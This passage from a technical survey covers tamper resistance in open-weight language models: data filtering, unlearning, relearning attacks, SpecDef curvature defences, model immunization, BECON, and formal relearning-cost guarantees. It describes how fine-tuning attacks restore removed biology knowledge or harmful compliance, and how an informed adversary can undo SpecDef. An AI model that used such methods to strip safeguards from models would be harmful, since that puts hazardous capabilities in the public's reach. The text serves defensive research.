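| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

With document filtering, a model nine times as large needed slightly less text to catch up. The largest model had trained on about 20 billion tokens and needed about 100,000 to relearn the topic, roughly the length of one book. As a share of pretraining, the text needed fell from about 0.006 to 0.0005 per cent. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models need proportionally less fine-tuning, although the filtered models start further behind. If the trend continues, leaving a topic out of the training data will protect large models less than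 the experiments on small ones suggest. This remains a guess, because neither study went beyond 1.8 billion weights.

These figures probably overstate how quickly a filtered model learns medicine. The target is the performance of an unfiltered model trained on educational web pages but not fine-tuned on research papers. A filtered model can catch up partly by learning the vocabulary and style of such papers, without learning many medical facts. Performance on tests that require specific answers may be harder to recover, which would help explain why filtering looked so much stronger in *Deep Ignorance*.

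*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests filtering in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting those proteins but not others, and the effect was stronger in larger models, up to 3 billion weights. Like the figure of 7,000, these results describe the models before an attack.

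### Training against the removed topic

The documents that a filter removes can also serve as negative examples. Every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, Glarou and Jaggi added one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. For the largest model, this raised the number of tokens needed for relearning from 100,000 to 2.09 million, with little effect on performance on general text. RMU, applied after pretraining with the same amount of medical text, raised it only to 150,000.

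This method goes beyond exact unlearning, because the forget set influences the final weights. The topic is about 20 times as hard to relearn in the suppressed model as in the filtered model, which is the natural reference. If that gap holds across training runs, it rules out a small ε, as explained earlier. A developer who worries about misuse may still value the extra resistance more than a certificate. The resistance is modest, though, since relearning takes 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01 per cent of what the model saw in pretraining.

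O'Brien and colleagues had less success when they had a language model rewrite the removed papers with false facts and added the results to the last stage of training. This slowed relearning slightly on tests that showed the model the answer options, but on other tests it often made the filtered model better at the topic. They suspect that even false papers made the model more familiar with biology and so better at guessing.

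### A higher cost of relearning

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that nobody can reactivate a capability that a model never learned. The results with Wikipedia text support this, but an adversary with relevant data can still teach the model the capability from scratch. None of these experiments suggests that leaving out a topic makes a model unable to learn it. Whether a filtered model meets the absolute standard therefore depends on the budget.

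The 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* takes little compute. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that one full run takes about ten hours on a single data-centre chip and costs about $50. Pretraining the model took more than 15,000 chip-hours. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much fine-tuning, and that anyone who can run 100 steps could almost certainly run many more.

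O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the greater obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and they think a collection of truly hazardous material would be harder to assemble because it takes rarer expertise. Their argument is reasonable, but they acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a collection affects the success of fine-tuning on it. The argument also implies that filtering protects best against people who lack expertise and least against a well-funded group with its own specialists.

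The protection also depends on what text the developer leaves out. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model with 1.7 billion weights that another team had trained without toxic and harmful text. Compared with an unfiltered model, it was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning that taught compliance with harmful requests, and it was more vulnerable to prompts full of examples. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for a general willingness to comply, which requires no special knowledge.

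According to Rathi and Radford, most leading AI companies already do some basic filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues found several public statements to that effect in 2025, but none with precise details of what the company had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. Without those details or a relearning test, outsiders can't estimate the resources an adversary would need to teach such a model what was filtered out.

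## Guarantees stated as a cost of relearning

No guarantee can rule out that someone will teach a published model a removed topic. Anyone with enough text on the topic and enough computing power can ignore the published weights and train a new model from scratch. At the chip-hours and prices given earlier, pretraining the filtered model of O'Brien and colleagues costs roughly $75,000. An adversary who already has the data never has to pay more than this for the knowledge, however well that model is protected. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* therefore excludes adversaries who can afford to train from scratch, as well as those who distil the model.

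### What the guarantee has to specify

Even a small budget means little until the attack is specified. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models recovered the knowledge after enough passes through the data, whichever unlearning method was tested, so the methods differ only in how long recovery takes. That time depends on the attack's learning rate and training data. At a learning rate of 0.000005, the models recovered almost nothing, and differences between methods appeared only at 0.00001 and above. Fine-tuning on a mixture of the forget and retain sets recovered more than fine-tuning on either alone.

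In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) build these details into a definition. They fix a dataset, a target loss and an attack protocol, which specifies the weights the adversary trains, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates), the learning rates and the random draws. The recovery time is the number of updates until the expected loss reaches the target. A certificate is a lower bound on this number for a class of published models, and it can cover a single protocol or every protocol in a family. If the adversary may alter the weights before training starts, the certificate must include a separate measure of how much work that takes.

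The absolute standard also needs a limit on the chance of success. Let M be the published model, D the data that the adversary can get, B a budget and s a test score. M meets the standard if, for every training procedure A in a stated class that uses only D and costs at most B,

Pr[score of A(M) ≥ s] ≤ r

where r is a small probability that covers the random choices of both developer and adversary. For example, a developer might claim that no AdamW fine-tuning run (AdamW is a common optimizer) on up to 25,000 papers, costing up to $10,000, has more than a 1 per cent chance of bringing the model above 40 per cent on a certain test. The table compares this definition with certified unlearning.

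| | Certified unlearning | Budgeted resistance |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The difference between two distributions of models | The chance that relearning succeeds |
| Point of comparison | A reference model that never used the forget set | A fixed test score |
| Training procedures | All, if they use nothing else from the developer's training run | A stated class |
| Adversary's data | Any, including the forget set | A stated collection |
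| Adversary's budget | Unlimited | A stated limit |
| Knowledge that the retain set implies | Allowed | Allowed only if the score stays below s |

Certified unlearning can cover every adversary because it does not by itself limit how well any of them will do. It can, however, be combined with a guarantee on the cost of relearning. If relearning within the budget succeeds on the reference model in at most 1 per cent of runs, a certificate with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 limits it to about 2.7 per cent on the unlearned model, but someone must first establish the 1 per cent bound.

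*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* connects a certificate to a number of training steps, but those are the developer's steps. It argues that some certificates make unlearning about as slow as retraining, and the argument also applies to computing time. The argument assumes that accepting a slightly lower chance of good accuracy would not save many steps, so the paper calls the result a tension rather than a strict impossibility.

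### Models that contain no information and still relearn quickly

Rosati and colleagues prove that a model with no information about the removed data can still relearn quickly. They use mutual information, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. If a developer excludes a randomly drawn set of documents from training, the weights have zero mutual information with those documents, but the model can still relearn in a single step.

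A simple version of the example has one weight w and one feature, which the model has already learned from other training data. The feature equals the right answer, +1 or −1, and the model outputs w times the feature. If w is 0, the output is 0 whatever the right answer is. With the loss ½(output − answer)² and a learning rate of 1, one step of gradient descent sets w to 1, and the model then gets every answer right. The retrained image classifiers that recognised a missing class after five photographs had similarly learned useful features from their other training data.

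Rosati and colleagues also ran a control that the earlier test-question attack on the filtered model lacked. The unfiltered model took a median of 125 updates to answer 60 per cent of its training questions correctly, and the filtered model took 150. Changing the unfiltered model's weights without changing its outputs raised its median to 225, while a similar change lowered the filtered model's to 125. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own. On questions held out of the fine-tuning, the filtered model scored 45 per cent with its original weights and 54 per cent with the changed weights, against 60 per cent for the unfiltered model. With only three runs of each, it is hard to tell whether the remaining gap is real.

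### Raising the curvature of the loss

A guarantee about the amount of training needed for relearning therefore has to limit how fast training can move a model towards the removed knowledge. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* limits this speed through the curvature of the loss, which sets the largest usable learning rate. In a direction with curvature c, gradient descent overshoots further at every step if the learning rate is above 2/c. Take the loss ½(10,000a² + b²), which has a steep direction, a, and a shallow one, b. The learning rate has to stay below 0.0002, so each step removes less than 0.02 per cent of the error in b, and removing 99 per cent of it takes about 23,000 steps. If the curvature were 1 in both directions, a learning rate of 1 would remove all the error in one step.

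The paper's method, SpecDef, raises the curvature of a finished model. A weight matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. The paper proves a lower bound on the curvature that grows with this value, though the bound also depends on how the neighbouring layers line up. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a factor such as 10,000 and adds layers that shrink the result by the same factor, so the outputs stay the same, as they did for the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) in the earlier example. Spectral reparameterization is the paper's general term for a change that raises the curvature to a chosen level and leaves the outputs almost unchanged.

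The experimenters applied SpecDef to five layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama model after another method had unlearned the biology in WMDP-Bio. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning on test questions raised the score above 60 per cent in 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef at a factor of 10,000, the score stayed at 17 to 20 per cent, and the model broke down after about ten steps at all five learning rates, meaning that its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled. Before any attack, SpecDef changed scores on four general tests by at most one percentage point.

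A factor that is too small can speed up learning instead of slowing it. In another experiment, fine-tuning taught a Llama model to comply with harmful requests. At the lowest learning rate, this took 293 steps without SpecDef but only 33 on average with a factor of 1,000, although at least one of the three runs broke down. The unbalanced version of the two-weight model also learned faster.

The theory covers gradient descent and related methods that use only the slope of the loss, with an extension to methods that also estimate its curvature. Muon, the most successful of the three optimizers tested that were designed to cope with uneven curvature, could still relearn WMDP-Bio at a factor of 1,000, but the model broke down at 100,000. The theory's formulas give the number of steps that is enough in the worst case, so they do not prove that a particular model needs that many. SpecDef also blocks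 fine-tuning on harmless data, which removes one of the main reasons to publish weights.

### How an informed adversary can undo the protection

The same paper proves a limit on its own approach. Under common assumptions about the other parts of a network, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without bound. An adversary who knows this can undo the protection with an overhead that grows linearly with the size of the model. In a test on a model that originally had 360 million weights, undoing the protection made the protected model about four times larger, or ten times larger when the developer had used a factor 100 times as high. In the ten-fold case, a fine-tuning step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, which is a small overhead for anyone who knows the method. The paper therefore recommends such methods against accidental damage to a model's safety training, but not against a determined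 adversary.

The paper extends this limit to every method that protects published weights by slowing down training, which is harder to accept. A developer could also try to trap the model at a bad solution or move its weights far from any good one. The paper rules out both because earlier research found that such bad solutions are rare and that pretrained weights usually start close to good ones. This is reasonable evidence but not a proof, and in the image classifiers of Siddiqui and colleagues, greater distance from the original weights was associated with greater resistance to relearning.

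A model protected by SpecDef would be distinguishable from a retrained one. Anyone who inspects its weights can see the enlarged singular values, and it breaks down under fine-tuning that would not break an ordinary retrained model.

### Immunization and the condition number

SpecDef slows all fine-tuning, but a developer would prefer to slow only the harmful kind. Researchers call this model immunization. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines it using the condition number κ, the largest curvature of the loss divided by the smallest. In the example with a and b, κ is 10,000. An immunized model's κ is much higher than the raw data's on the harmful task and no higher on the original task, where the model performs about as well as before.

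Zheng and colleagues analyze linear models and an adversary who trains only a new linear layer on top of the model's features. Each step of gradient descent then multiplies the squared distance from the best weights by at most 1 − 1/κ. Guaranteeing a 99 per cent reduction takes about 44 steps if κ is 10, and about 46,000 if κ is 10,000. They also show that immunization is impossible if the harmful and harmless data vary along exactly the same directions, in the same order of importance, because no set of features can then make one task harder without doing the same to the other.

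The definition requires learning from the immunized features to be much harder than learning from the raw data, so an adversary with a linear model can avoid the immunization by using the raw data. The experiments went beyond the theory to deep networks for images, where the features are more useful and an adversary loses more by ignoring them.

The formula also gives only an upper bound on the remaining distance, so the distance itself can fall quickly even when the bound falls slowly. If only a is wrong in the example above, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0001 corrects it in one step, even though κ is 10,000.

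### Relearning convergence delay

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose a measure that covers the whole course of relearning. It sums the gap between the model's error on the forget set and the lowest error that training can reach. In their image-classification tests, they sum the error rate itself over 100 epochs of fine-tuning on the forget set. A higher total means slower relearning.

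In one comparison, the retrained model scored 44.91, random relabelling 30.82, SCRUB 8.37 and ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set 4.32. If accuracy never fell during relearning, these totals imply that the retrained model needed at least 31 epochs to reach 80 per cent accuracy and the fine-tuned model needed at most 21.

The total can hide differences that matter for a budget. A model that gets 90 per cent of the images wrong for ten epochs and none thereafter scores 9, as does a model that gets 9 per cent wrong for all 100 epochs. If the developer wants accuracy to stay below 50 per cent for five epochs, the first model passes and the second fails, because its accuracy is already 91 per cent before the attack starts.

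The paper's main theorem assumes a convex loss, gradient descent with the learning rate set to one over the largest curvature, and a condition number κ that never rises during training. Under these assumptions, the delay is at most κ times the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. With κ = 1,000 and a gap of 2, the delay is between 0 and 2,000. The theorem therefore puts an upper limit on the effort an adversary needs, but it does not guarantee developers any delay.

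Tran and Woo use the theorem to guide an unlearning method. The method trains on the retain set, can also raise the loss on the forget set, and repeatedly mixes a little random initialization noise into the weights. On TinyImageNet with 30 per cent of the images removed, the noise-only version differed from the retrained model by an average of 2.4 percentage points across accuracy and membership inference, compared with 5.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. It also had a long delay, though the retrained model had the longest in nearly every test. The method resembles retraining more closely than SpecDef does, because that is one of its aims, but it has no certificate.

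Tran and Woo also tested an adversary that the theorem does not cover. They removed nudity from the image generator Stable Diffusion and relearned it with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. Adding their method to two existing ones cut the delay from 538 to 517 and from 530 to 507, so the models relearned slightly faster. They list this as a limitation, and they had no retrained image generator for comparison.

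### Plateaus

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) has a theorem about the number of relearning steps. It assumes that the adversary's data resemble the forget set and that fine-tuning changes the model's internal features linearly. Under these assumptions, the number of steps needed to reverse a change in some direction is inversely proportional to the features' variance in that direction. If one direction has a hundredth of the variance of another, a change along it takes a hundred times as many steps to reverse. Unlearning should therefore make its changes in low-variance directions. The linear approximation gets worse as the weights move, so the theorem is least reliable for long attacks.

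*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) makes the objection about upper bounds described above and adds a lower bound on the loss that remains. The main idea is that one step of gradient descent on a convex loss can lower it by at most the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a squared length of at most 1, 60 steps can lower the loss by no more than 0.6. High curvature keeps the learning rate small, and a flat region (a plateau) around the published weights keeps the gradients small.

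The proof assumes that the adversary uses ordinary gradient descent on the whole dataset at once, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. The bound depends on the gradients along the entire path of the attack. A developer can flatten the loss around the published weights, but an adversary who trains for long enough will leave that flat region.

Their method, BECON, penalises any quick fall in the harmful loss and raises an estimate of the condition number. They added it to an existing unlearning method, NPO, and used NPO with and without BECON to remove WMDP-Bio from Zephyr-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. After relearning on 60 examples, the model with BECON answered 36 per cent of the questions correctly and the one without it 63 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent. When they varied the number of passes through the data instead of the number of examples,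 the figures after three passes were 26 and 51 per cent.

These differences are large, but the attack was small and used a single learning rate, 0.00001. Results at one rate can be misleading. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, a Llama model protected by TAR scored only 31 per cent on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps at a rate of 0.000001, but passed 60 per cent in 66 steps at 0.00001.

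Nguyen and colleagues varied the attack when they tested whether fine-tuning could make Llama-2-7B comply with harmful requests. They used AdamW on small batches, which the proof does not cover. With BECON, the share of harmful answers was 1 per cent after five epochs, 27 per cent after 20 and 52.5 per cent after 100. The last figure is close to the 55 and 56 per cent for the two rival defences in the main comparison. Raising the learning rate had a similar effect. They conclude that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it".

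The BECON paper does not compare the method with a retrained model, so nobody knows whether a Zephyr model that had never seen the biology would need more or fewer than 60 examples to learn it. BECON has no term that pulls the weights towards those of a retrained model, and it uses the harmful data to shape the loss around the published weights, so there is no reason to expect the result to be indistinguishable from a retrained model.
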